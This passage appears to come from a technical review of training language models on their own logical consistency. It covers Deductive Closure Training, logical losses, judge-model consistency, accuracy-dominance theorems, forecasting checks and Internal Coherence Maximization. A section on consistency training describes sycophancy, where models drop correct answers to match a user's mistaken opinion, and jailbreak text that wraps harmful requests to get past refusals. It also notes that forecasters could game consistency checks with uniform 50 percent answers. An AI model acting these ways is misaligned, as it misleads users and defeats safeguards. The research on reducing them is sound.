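For a seed and its related texts r₁ to rₙ, step 5 chooses the labelling T that maximises

c(T) × p(t₀) × p(t₁) × … × p(tₙ)

Here p(t₀) is the probability of the label assigned to the seed, and p(tⱼ) is the probability of the label assigned to text rⱼ. The factor c(T) is 1 if the labelling is consistent and 0 if it isn't. A labelling that marks the seed true is consistent only if it marks every implied text true and every contradicting text false. If it marks the seed false, the other texts can have any labels. The calculation is the same as in the P, Q and R example, except that the method treats the implications as certain. Since the seed's label can change,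 the method can correct a false claim that the model wrote at the start.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that training on self-written text can help if enough of the seeds that lead to a question are correct, and if seeing a correct seed makes the model sufficiently more accurate on that question. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and at least 80 percent of the seeds that lead to it are correct, the proof requires that seeing a correct seed raise the model's accuracy to at least 50 percent on average. Correct seeds alone would then make at least 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent of the answers to that question in the training data correct, and any correct answers that follow from wrong seeds would add to this. The proof covers a simplified version without the consistency step, so it explains how a model can learn from text it wrote but leaves open whether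 removing contradictions adds anything.

### Results with self-generated seeds

The training signal comes entirely from the model only when the model also generates the seed claims. In this version, Akyürek and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B ten times for ten claims and removed duplicates. They tested the trained model on CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about people, places and other entities. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

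| Method | Texts generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training, four labelled examples in the prompt | – | 71.7% |
| Training on seeds only | 93 | 80.0% |
| Adding implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
| Adding implications and contradictions, with the consistency step | 586 | 83.5% |
| Adding the double-check as well | 313 | 83.7% |

The consistency step added 6 points, so choosing a consistent labelling apparently improved the training data. But most of the gain over the untrained model didn't depend on logical relations. Training only on the seeds, with labels based on the model's own probabilities, raised accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 11.8 for the method with the consistency step. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant.

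Even this version has some outside help. The prompt for truth probabilities includes a few claims with gold labels, and the prompts for implications and contradictions also include examples. These show the model how to do the task but don't give it any of the test set's answers.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested the models on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The table gives percentages of pairs, except for accuracy, which covers all 500 claims. The "both labelled false" column is calculated from the other reported figures.

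| Method | Both labelled true | Both labelled false | Both correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Seeds only | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Contradictions only | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 73.0 |

Training on contradictions reduced the share of pairs in which the model labelled both claims true by almost two thirds, but it doubled the share in which it labelled both false. Labelling both false is consistent, since Zendaya could have grown up somewhere else, but it is still a mistake. The model was more consistent than the one trained on seeds alone, but no more accurate. It seems to have become more consistent partly by accepting fewer claims.

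### Results with outside seeds

When the seeds come from a trusted source, the method fixes their labels as true and uses the model to work out what follows from them. Akyürek and colleagues sampled 20 claims with gold labels from the CREAK training set and used the true ones as seeds. Accuracy was 77.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.6 percent with Deductive Closure Training, and 81.7 percent with Deductive Closure Training plus the double-check. Combining this data with data from self-generated seeds raised accuracy to 84.9 percent.

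The researchers also gave the method the test claims without their labels. Training the model on related claims it wrote for each test claim gave 84.5 percent accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3 percent, but double-checking them raised it to 85.5 percent. For comparison, repairing the model's answers without training it, much as ConCoRD does, gave 77.7 percent.

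In another set of tests, the seeds were new facts to teach the model. The MQUAKE benchmark uses deliberately false statements, so that a model can't have learned them already, and tests it with questions that require combining them with other knowledge. After training on 1,000 such statements, the model answered 4.1 percent of the questions as intended with ordinary fine-tuning, and 15.4 percent with the best version of Deductive Closure Training. These results show that the method can teach a model what follows from a claim, whether the claim is true or false. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make a model produce consistent misinformation.

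Learning a fact doesn't automatically teach a model to state it in reverse. After fine-tuning on statements naming celebrities' parents, the model correctly named the child of a given parent only 2.2 percent of the time. Deductive Closure Training raised this to 48.3 percent. For statements that matched people with descriptions, it raised accuracy on the reversed questions from 3.7 to 10.7 percent in one direction and from 3.0 to 15.7 percent in the other. Akyürek and colleagues used a general prompt for implications, so the model had to generate the reversed statements itself.

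### When the model judges its own implications

The implications are beliefs too, and they may be wrong. If P doesn't really imply Q, enforcing the implication can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The double-check suggests this is a problem in practice. It removed almost half of the texts generated from self-written seeds, and 26 of the 40 generated from trusted ones. Without it, adding implications and contradictions to the claims related to the test set did more harm than good.

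Imperfect checks can still help. ConCoRD's automatic judgements of how claims relate gave better accuracy than rules that people had collected, partly because the system could ignore low-confidence judgements. But those judgements came from a separate model, trained on human-labelled examples of implication and contradiction. In Deductive Closure Training, the same model generates the claims, judges how they relate and estimates the probabilities, so a shared error can affect all three steps.

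A model that believes whales are fish may write "whales have gills" as an implication, confirm that it follows, and find it probable. The implication is reasonable, but both claims are false, and there is no contradiction to repair. In the P, Q and R example, the repair could reject P only because the model correctly doubted Q and R. If the model had given Q and R each a probability of 0.8, all its labels would have been consistent and wrong. Training on these labels would then reinforce the misconception and its consequences.

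Akyürek and colleagues also applied the method only to direct consequences of each seed. It may take several steps of reasoning to find that a misconception conflicts with something else the model knows. Following longer chains of reasoning could expose more errors, but it would also give the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Training on a logical loss

Calanzone and colleagues put logical rules directly into the training objective. Their LoCo-LMs (logically consistent language models) use a semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's labels satisfy a rule. If p and q are the probabilities of two claims, treated as independent, the loss for "the first implies the second" is

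loss = −log[1 − p(1 − q)]

The term p(1 − q) is the probability of the forbidden labelling, in which the first claim is true and the second false. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the rule has a probability of 0.44 and the loss is 0.82. Lowering p or raising q by 0.01 reduces the loss by nearly the same amount, so a training step tends to do both. If both claims are false, lowering p makes the model more accurate, but raising q makes it less accurate.

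Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) acknowledge in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, an earlier version of the work, that this loss improves consistency but can reduce factual accuracy. They therefore add known facts. If the first claim is known to be true, the only labelling that satisfies both the fact and the rule makes both claims true, and the loss becomes −log(pq). This resolves the ambiguity, but gold labels now determine which claim changes.

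With facts about only seven animals and plants and the BeliefBank rules, this training raised Macaw's F1 from 81 to 96 and its consistency from 83 to 99 on claims about other species. ConCoRD reached 91 on both. The rules helped most when gold labels were scarce. When the training data included 75 percent of the available facts, ordinary fine-tuning reached an F1 of 97, slightly above the 95 reached with the logical loss.

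The method also assumes that the rules are correct, and Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on wrong rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) proves guarantees for a related approach that adjusts graded probabilities as little as possible.

### Consistency on one relation but not another

Learning to follow one logical rule doesn't necessarily teach a model to follow others. Calanzone and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on different rules and measured its F1 score on facts, negation consistency and implication consistency, all reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

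| Training | F1 on facts | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 34 | 45 |
| Negation rule | 22 | 48 | 14 |
| Implications and known facts | 98 | 1 | 99 |
| All of these combined | 75 | 82 | 76 |

After training on implications, the model gave a claim and its negation the same label 99 percent of the time. It had become very accurate on the kinds of sentence it had trained on, but apparently hadn't learned how "not" changes their meaning. Training on all the data together fixed most of this problem but made the model somewhat less accurate on facts.

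The negation rule contains no gold labels, so training on it alone is the closest of the four to using consistency as the only signal. It made the model more consistent on negation but much less consistent on implications. The paper's text describes an improvement in factual accuracy, but its reported scores drop from 27 to 22. A drop is plausible because a model can satisfy the rule by changing either of two conflicting labels, including the correct one.

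Consistency transferred to new subjects when the type of rule stayed the same. Calanzone and colleagues tested the trained models on EntailmentBank, a collection of scientific arguments with several linked steps. Models trained on implications were more consistent on these arguments than the original model, but training only on negation didn't help. The researchers recommend training on the rules that matter for the intended task, or on a combination of rules if those aren't known.

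### One verdict or many

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that judge whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. Six models judged 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judge saw all the rules together in one condition and, in the other, one rule at a time with any others needed to understand it.

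A conversation breaks the set of rules if it breaks at least one of them. With "no" counted as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1, consistency therefore requires that

verdict on the whole set = the highest verdict on any single rule

All six models often failed this test. They were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. The models were usually more lenient when they saw all the rules together. For instance, one model decided that an answer about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it saw the full set of rules.

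The conflict arose mainly because a model judged the same rule differently when other rules surrounded it, rather than because its logic was faulty. When a model had to judge every rule within the same response, its overall verdict almost always agreed with those judgements. Telling the models to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency in some of them and increased it in others.

Liao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make one model's verdict on the whole set of rules agree with the verdicts it had given on single rules before training. This can substantially reduce inconsistency without gold labels. But the researchers say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid, so the consistency requirement alone doesn't determine which verdicts to change.

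That choice could have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose a conversation breaks none of the 57 rules, but each single-rule verdict has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a violation. The judge would then report at least one violation about 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Training the overall verdict to match would make the judge consistent, but it would also make the judge report violations in most conversations that break no rules. If the single-rule verdicts are right and the overall verdict is too lenient, the same training would correct the error.

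## What repairing incoherent probabilities guarantees

A rule that two verdicts must agree doesn't determine which of them should change. With probabilities, both can change a little. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3, lowering each by 0.1 makes them add up to 1, as coherence requires. A theorem guarantees that this repair reduces the model's total error whether the claim is true or false. This theorem is the strongest argument for expecting coherence to improve accuracy, because it doesn't assume anything about which of the model's beliefs are right.

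### The accuracy-dominance argument

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem for squared errors. The philosopher James Joyce built an argument about rational belief on the same idea in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). Predd and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, then extended the theorem to a wide class of other error measures. For squared errors, the argument runs as follows:

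1. A probability is more accurate the closer it is to the claim's truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. For a probability p and a truth value v, the squared error is (p − v)². The average over a set of claims is the Brier score, and lower scores are better.
2. However the facts turn out, they are coherent. Exactly one of A and not-A is true, and whatever follows from a true claim is also true.
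3. Probabilities are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of truth values that the claims could have together. A and not-A can have the values (1, 0) or (0, 1), so 0.8 and 0.2 are coherent because they equal 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1).
4. If each claim has its own axis, a set of probabilities is a point in space. The coherent points form a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. For any point outside such a region, the nearest point inside is closer to everything in the region than the outside point is.
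5. The region contains every possible combination of truth values. The nearest coherent set of probabilities therefore has a lower total squared error than the incoherent one, however the facts turn out.

Step 4 follows from the angle at the nearest point. The line back to the original point and the line to any other point in the region must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step along the second line would lead to a coherent point even closer to the original. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

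error before ≥ error after + squared distance moved

with equality when the angle is exactly 90 degrees.

In philosophers' terms, the repaired probabilities accuracy-dominate the original ones. Predd and colleagues also proved that nothing dominates a coherent set of probabilities. Joyce's argument needs one more premise, that it is irrational to hold a set of beliefs when some other set is certain to be more accurate. Someone training a model doesn't need this premise, because the mathematical result already guarantees a lower error.

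### The pair 0.9 and 0.3

If a model assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.3 to not-A, the nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares the total squared error of this pair with that of the original pair and two other coherent pairs.

| A | not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
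| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The repair reduces the error by 0.02 in both cases, which is the squared distance the probabilities moved (0.1² + 0.1²). When the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 + d, the reduction is d²/2, so it depends only on how incoherent the probabilities were, regardless of how wrong they were. If A is false, the model is still confidently wrong after the repair, and its error is 1.28, compared with 0.50 if it had assigned a probability of 0.5 to both A and its negation.

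Most other coherent pairs are not guaranteed to reduce the error. Keeping A at 0.9 and lowering not-A to 0.1 gives a very small error if A is true, but raises the error from 1.30 to 1.62 if A is false. Only coherent pairs with A between about 0.78 and 0.81 have a lower error than the original pair in both cases. A training method that rewards coherence alone does not favor this narrow range.

The guarantee also applies only to the total squared error. If A is true, the repair raises the error on A from 0.01 to 0.04 but lowers the error on not-A from 0.09 to 0.04, so the total falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons between different models. A coherent model that gives A a probability of 0.2 has a total error of 1.28 if A is true, far worse than the incoherent pair's 0.10.

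The gain can exceed the squared distance when the claims have more possible combinations of truth values. Suppose P implies Q, and a model gives P a probability of 0.8 and Q 0.3. Coherence requires Q to be at least as probable as P, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.55. The error falls by 0.125 if both claims are true or both are false, and by 0.625 if only Q is true. The repair in the previous section had to label two similar claims true or false. It accepted both, which could add a second mistake to the first. Moving both probabilities to 0.55 avoids committing to either label.

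### The choice of error measure

The theorem doesn't hold for every measure of error. One exception is absolute error, the size of the gap between p and v. The pair 0.9 and 0.3 has a total absolute error of 0.4 if A is true and 1.6 if A is false. The repaired pair has the same totals, and no coherent pair has a lower total in both cases.

Incoherent probabilities can even have a lower absolute error than coherent ones. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. Giving each a probability of one third is coherent and has a total absolute error of 4/3 whoever wins. The total error falls to 1 if each gets a probability of 0, which is incoherent because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

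Predd and colleagues therefore require a strictly proper score, under which forecasters expect the lowest error only when they report their real probabilities. Absolute error is not strictly proper. Someone who is 70 percent sure of rain expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 70 percent, but only 0.30 from reporting 100 percent. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

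Different proper scores can lead to different repairs. For probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for not-A, the nearest coherent pair by the logarithmic score is about 0.82 and 0.18. This pair has a lower log loss than the original whether A is true or false, but if A is false, its squared error is 1.35, compared with 1.30 before the repair. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman objected to Joyce that if several measures of accuracy are acceptable and each leads to a different repair, it isn't clear that an incoherent person has a reason to adopt any one of those repairs. In this example, though, 0.8 and 0.2 beats the original pair on both measures.

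### Equivalent prompts

Mohri and colleagues proved a result of the same form for models that answer differently when the wording of a question changes. They pair each prompt with an equivalent one, such as a paraphrase, and call a model coherent if it gives the same probabilities to the possible answers under both. The repair is again a projection: it replaces the original model with the nearest coherent one. They measure distance by a Bregman divergence, a family that includes squared distance and the measure behind the logarithmic score. Their main theorem states that

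distance from ideal to repaired ≤ distance from ideal to original − distance from repaired to original

The ideal model in this theorem gives the correct probabilities. The theorem assumes that this model is coherent, and this assumption replaces the premise that the facts are coherent.

Suppose a model chooses between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. It gives Canberra a probability of 60 percent under one wording and 10 percent under another, and the two wordings are equally common. A repair that minimizes squared distance replaces both probabilities with their average, 35 percent. The total squared error over both answers and both wordings falls from 1.94 to 1.69, as the theorem guarantees. But the repair makes Sydney the more probable answer under both wordings, when previously Canberra was more probable under the first. Accuracy, measured as the share of questions answered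 correctly, therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.

The theorem guarantees an improvement at least as large as the distance the repair moves the model. This distance can be calculated without gold labels because it depends only on how much the model's answers differ between wordings. Mohri and colleagues also show that a partial repair still guarantees an improvement if the remaining disagreement is small enough compared with the original.

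The premise about the ideal model fails if the prompts aren't equivalent. For example, someone might wrongly pair "Is Lagos the largest city in Nigeria?", where the answer is yes, with "Is Lagos the capital of Nigeria?", where it is no. A model that gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, is nearly right on both questions. Making the probabilities coherent moves both to 0.5 and raises their total squared error from 0.02 to 0.50.

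A second theorem allows for slightly wrong pairings. For squared distance, the repair still helps if the ideal model's distance from its nearest coherent model is less than a quarter of the distance that the repair moves the original. For Lagos, these distances are 0.50 and 0.32, so the condition fails by a wide margin. A language model's paraphrases will probably include some wrong pairings, and the repair does the most harm where the original model correctly distinguished between two questions.

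The theorem also applies to an exact projection onto a convex set of models, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The models that a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent don't generally form such a set, and gradient updates only approximate the nearest model. Training also uses only a limited sample of prompts. Mohri and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case, and point out that the nearest coherent model on the sample may be farther from the ideal, because training minimises the distance to the original model rather than to the ideal.

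### No repair suits every measure

Mohri and colleagues show with a counterexample that a repair meant to work for a whole family of error measures can make a model worse. The repair chooses the coherent model whose largest distance from the original, over all the measures in the family, is as small as possible. It is a natural choice for someone unsure which measure matters.

Their model is certain of option 1 under one prompt and certain of option 2 under an equivalent prompt. The cautious approach gives each option 50 percent under both prompts. If option 2 is correct, the original model was perfect on the second prompt, and the repair makes that answer worse. A measure of distance from the ideal could multiply the squared error on option 2 under the second prompt by M and leave the other errors unchanged. The distance is then 1 before the repair and (3 + M)/8 after it, so the repaired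 model is worse whenever M is greater than 5.

The paper then proves two stronger limits for families that include all weighted squared distances:

- Only the average of the model's answers to equivalent prompts can improve it by every measure. If the set of permitted models doesn't contain this average, no coherent model can offer the guarantee.
- Even the average fails if the family includes a measure under which averaging two sets of probabilities can increase their mean distance from the truth.

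For training, this means choosing an error measure first and then a repair that suits it.

### Distributional alignment games

A reasoning model can reach the same final answer through a huge number of different texts. Making the texts themselves equally probable under every wording would be unnecessarily strict, but the probability of an answer is the sum over all the texts that lead to it, which nobody can compute directly. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, get around this by treating training as a game between two players. One is the model, which has to stay close to its original version. The other is a target, a set of probabilities over final answers. For a fixed target, the model's best response is

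new probability of a text ∝ its original probability × the target's probability of its answer

If 60 percent of a model's texts lead to one answer and 40 percent to another, and the target gives these answers 80 and 20 percent, the new shares are 86 and 14 percent. The relative probabilities of texts with the same answer don't change. The paper proves that the equilibrium of the game, where neither player can do better by changing alone, solves the original problem. In practice, a program estimates a target from sampled answers, reinforcement learning moves the model towards it, and the two steps repeat.

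To make the model coherent, the target has to combine its answers to several wordings. The exact solution for the logarithmic measure is the geometric mean, which multiplies each answer's probabilities under the n wordings, takes the nth root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The paper also considers the ordinary average and a majority vote over all the samples. The next table applies all three to the Canberra example, assuming that the model matches the target exactly and that the vote follows the average probabilities. Log loss uses natural logarithms, and both errors are totals over the two wordings.

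| Target | Probability of Canberra | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% and 10% | 1.94 | 2.81 |
| Average | 35% | 1.69 | 2.10 |
| Geometric mean | 29% | 2.02 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 4.00 | unlimited |

The geometric mean lowers the log loss, as the theory guarantees, but slightly raises the squared error. The average lowers both. The majority vote is as coherent as the other targets, but it gives the correct answer zero probability. Like the choice of 0.9 and 0.1 for A and not-A, it improves the scores a lot if the favoured answer is right and worsens them a lot if it is wrong.

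Mohri and colleagues prove that the average works almost as well as the geometric mean when the answers under different wordings are already similar. Their bound is loosest when the answers differ most, which is also when there is the most inconsistency to repair. For mathematics, they train on the majority vote instead, because the average leaves probability spread over several answers, and a problem with one correct answer needs a more concentrated training target. They call the vote a heuristic approximation, and their guarantee doesn't cover it.

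Their method, Coherence-GRPO, samples answers to a question and to one paraphrase of it, pools them, and rewards every response that matches the most frequent answer in the pool. A second method, Pairwise-GRPO, rewards a response for its average similarity to the others in the pool, so it also works when a program can't extract a definite answer. The researchers trained three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A trivia answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

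| Model | GSM8K before | Coherence | Pairwise | TriviaQA before | Coherence | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |

Every model improved at mathematics. On trivia, the majority vote made almost no difference, while rewarding similarity appeared to help a great deal. Some of that improvement probably came from phrasing. Phi-3-mini gained 13.5 points on exact matches but only 7.8 on a score that credits partial word matches, so it may have learned to drop extra words around answers it already knew. The reported results compare each model only with its own starting point, so they don't show whether the paraphrases added anything to ordinary training on repeated answers, which can produce gains of this size by itself.

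### Consistency checks on forecasts

Forecasting is a good test of whether more coherent probabilities are also more accurate, because the correct answers become known later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events, each in a separate query, and checked whether the answers followed ten rules. One rule is that the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A should equal the probability that both happen.

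Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The betting market pays according to the logarithmic score, so this profit equals the guaranteed reduction in log loss from repairing the probabilities. If a forecaster gave an event a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3, the trader would move the prices to 0.82 and 0.18 and earn at least 0.067 whether or not the event happened. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when the guaranteed profit reached 0.01, roughly the amount for an event given 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

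OpenAI's o1-mini, then a recent reasoning model, broke the negation rule by this standard in 58 percent of cases based on questions from prediction platforms and 52 percent of cases based on news articles. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that newer models still often break such rules across separate conversations.

Paleka and colleagues also compared forecasters' consistency violations with their Brier scores on questions whose answers had become known. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

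| Rule | Prediction platforms | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability (the A and B example) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency was therefore a useful sign of accuracy for some rules and nearly useless for others. The accuracy-dominance theorem doesn't imply any of these correlations, because it is only about how a forecaster compares with its own repaired version. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the relationship to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten rules combined. The sample of forecasters was small.

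Researchers built ArbitrageForecaster to test whether making a forecaster consistent improves it. It takes a question, generates related ones, asks GPT-4o-mini for the probability of each, and returns the repaired probability for the original question. The resulting forecasts are still not fully consistent. If a question gets 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of that 0.7, repairing each question with the next one gives about 0.55 and 0.65 for the first two, which still differ. Repeating the repair up to four times brought the forecasts closer together, but each repetition required many more queries.

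The system became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, especially negation. Its consistency on other rules and the accuracy of its forecasts did not reliably improve.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error over all the related questions, because the test scored only the original one. With squared errors, the repaired error on a claim is the average of the original errors on the claim and its negation, minus d²/4. In the 0.9 and 0.3 example, if A is true, the original errors are 0.01 on A and 0.09 on not-A, so the repaired error on A is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If a model usually forecasts the original question better than its negation, the repair can easily make the original forecast worse. Mistakes in the generated questions could add to the problem.

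Paleka and colleagues suggest training models directly on their consistency measures, but warn that a forecaster could pass the negation and paraphrase checks by giving every event a probability of 50 percent. They expect many checks at once to be harder to satisfy without a coherent picture of the world, and propose picking checks at random during training or having an opponent search for questions the model answers inconsistently.

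### Choosing which answer to trust

Developers sometimes know in advance which of two conflicting answers is more likely to be right. For example, a sycophantic model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user mentions a mistaken opinion. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond as if the opinion weren't there. They did the same with the text that jailbreaks wrap around a harmful request to get past a model's refusal.

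One of their methods, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model first answers a clean question. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer to a version of the question in which the user favours a wrong option. The clean answer is a fixed pseudo-label, so training changes only the answer to the biased prompt.

The accuracy-dominance theorem doesn't justify such a one-sided repair. Suppose that, in the Canberra example, the 60 percent came from a clean prompt and the 10 percent from one in which the user suggested Sydney. Copying the clean answer would reduce the total squared error from 1.94 to 0.64, a much larger reduction than averaging gives. Copying the biased answer would be equally coherent but would raise the error to 3.24, so getting the larger reduction depends on knowing which prompt to trust.

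Irpan and colleagues also tried to make the model's internal activity match on the two prompts. They first tested this without training, by replacing the activity on the biased prompt with the activity recorded on the clean one. This raised the share of questions on which the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's suggestion from 49 to 86 percent. Replacing the activity at only one layer gave 65 percent. The corresponding training method compares activity only on the text that both prompts share at the end, because including the rest made training unstable.

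Both training methods reduced sycophancy about equally in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but training on answers worked better against jailbreaks. Training on clean answers didn't lower accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, and raised it by about two standard errors in the two largest Gemma models. Fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, generally gave worse results on both sycophancy and accuracy, which suggests that it's better to use the current model's own answers.

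The method still relies on outside judgement. Developers decide that the user's opinion is irrelevant, and they needed to know which options were wrong to build the training set. In real conversations, a user's opinion can be good evidence, such as when a doctor describes a patient. An ideal model would then answer differently with and without the opinion, so training a model to give the same answer could reduce accuracy. The model's answer without the opinion, which serves as a pseudo-label, may also be wrong.

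## Labels that predict one another

The rules in the last two sections connect only claims that someone has paired up, such as a claim and its negation or two wordings of one question. They don't connect "honesty is more harmless than lying" with "correct code is more harmless than code that cheats on its tests", though anyone who knows what "harmless" means would expect both claims to have the same label. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, uses a pretrained model's predictions of which labels go together to label a whole set of claims without gold labels. The labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning. *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* describes a related method that also predicts the labels of many inputs together.

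### The score

ICM scores each possible labelling of a dataset D. The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and the prompt gives the other labelled claims as examples before xᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can infer from the examples.

Labels can also predict one another for a useless reason. After a hundred claims all labelled "true", the model will expect "true" again, so giving every claim the same label scores very well. The score therefore subtracts I(D), the number of contradictions, with each contradictory pair counted in both orders:

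U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. Making this adjustment doesn't require gold labels.

The earlier example shows how the two parts work together. Two of its four statements compare lying with honesty, and the other two compare hacking unit tests with writing correct code. Wen and colleagues give no numbers for this example, so suppose the model assigns the following probabilities to each label, given the other three.

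| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Lying and hacking more harmless | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| Honesty and hacking more harmless | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The labels in the second row also follow a single rule, always marking the more harmful option, so they predict one another fairly well. They score lower than the labels in the first row because the statements contain the word "harmless", and the model has learned what that word means.

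With α = 50, the contradictory labelling in the last row would score −14.3, higher than the first row's −21.1. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions. Their search therefore also repairs contradictions directly.

### The search

Even 100 claims have more possible labellings than any computer could check. ICM instead improves one labelling step by step, using a version of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck:

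1. The program picks eight claims, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another claim. This can be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes, but the program favours unlabelled claims that a rule connects to labelled ones.
3. The claim gets whichever label the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and picks the one with the highest score.
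5. If the total score has risen, the new labels stay. If it has fallen by Δ, they stay with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise the program restores the old ones. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82 percent chance of being kept at the first step and about a 21 percent chance at the thousandth.

When existing labels are wrong, a correct new label may contradict several of them, and the search would probably reject it if it scored the labels before repairing the contradictions. The search starts with labels on only some of the claims. With none, the model has no examples to learn the task from and guesses almost at random. Starting with labels on every claim, whether random or the model's own first guesses, often left the search stuck with a poor labelling.

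### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three kinds of claim. GSM8K claims give a solution to a school mathematics problem, and TruthfulQA claims give an answer to a question that invites a common misconception. Alpaca claims state that one of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless. Each training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 claims. The researchers used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the others. The table shows the models' accuracy on separate test claims after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

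| Task | ICM labels | Gold or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

The Alpaca comparison is less demanding than the other two. One person wrote each training label, while four people voted on each gold label in the test set, so the human training labels that ICM outperformed were probably noisy.

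ICM also worked on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators picked the man's post only about 60 percent of the time. ICM reached 79.7 percent without help from people who could do the task, and gold labels reached 80.5 percent, so the model's knowledge seems to have limited accuracy. The method failed completely when Wen and colleagues favored poems that mention the sun, a preference no model could guess.

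The results were so close to those from gold labels that the researchers were suspicious. They reran the method on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on a pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet

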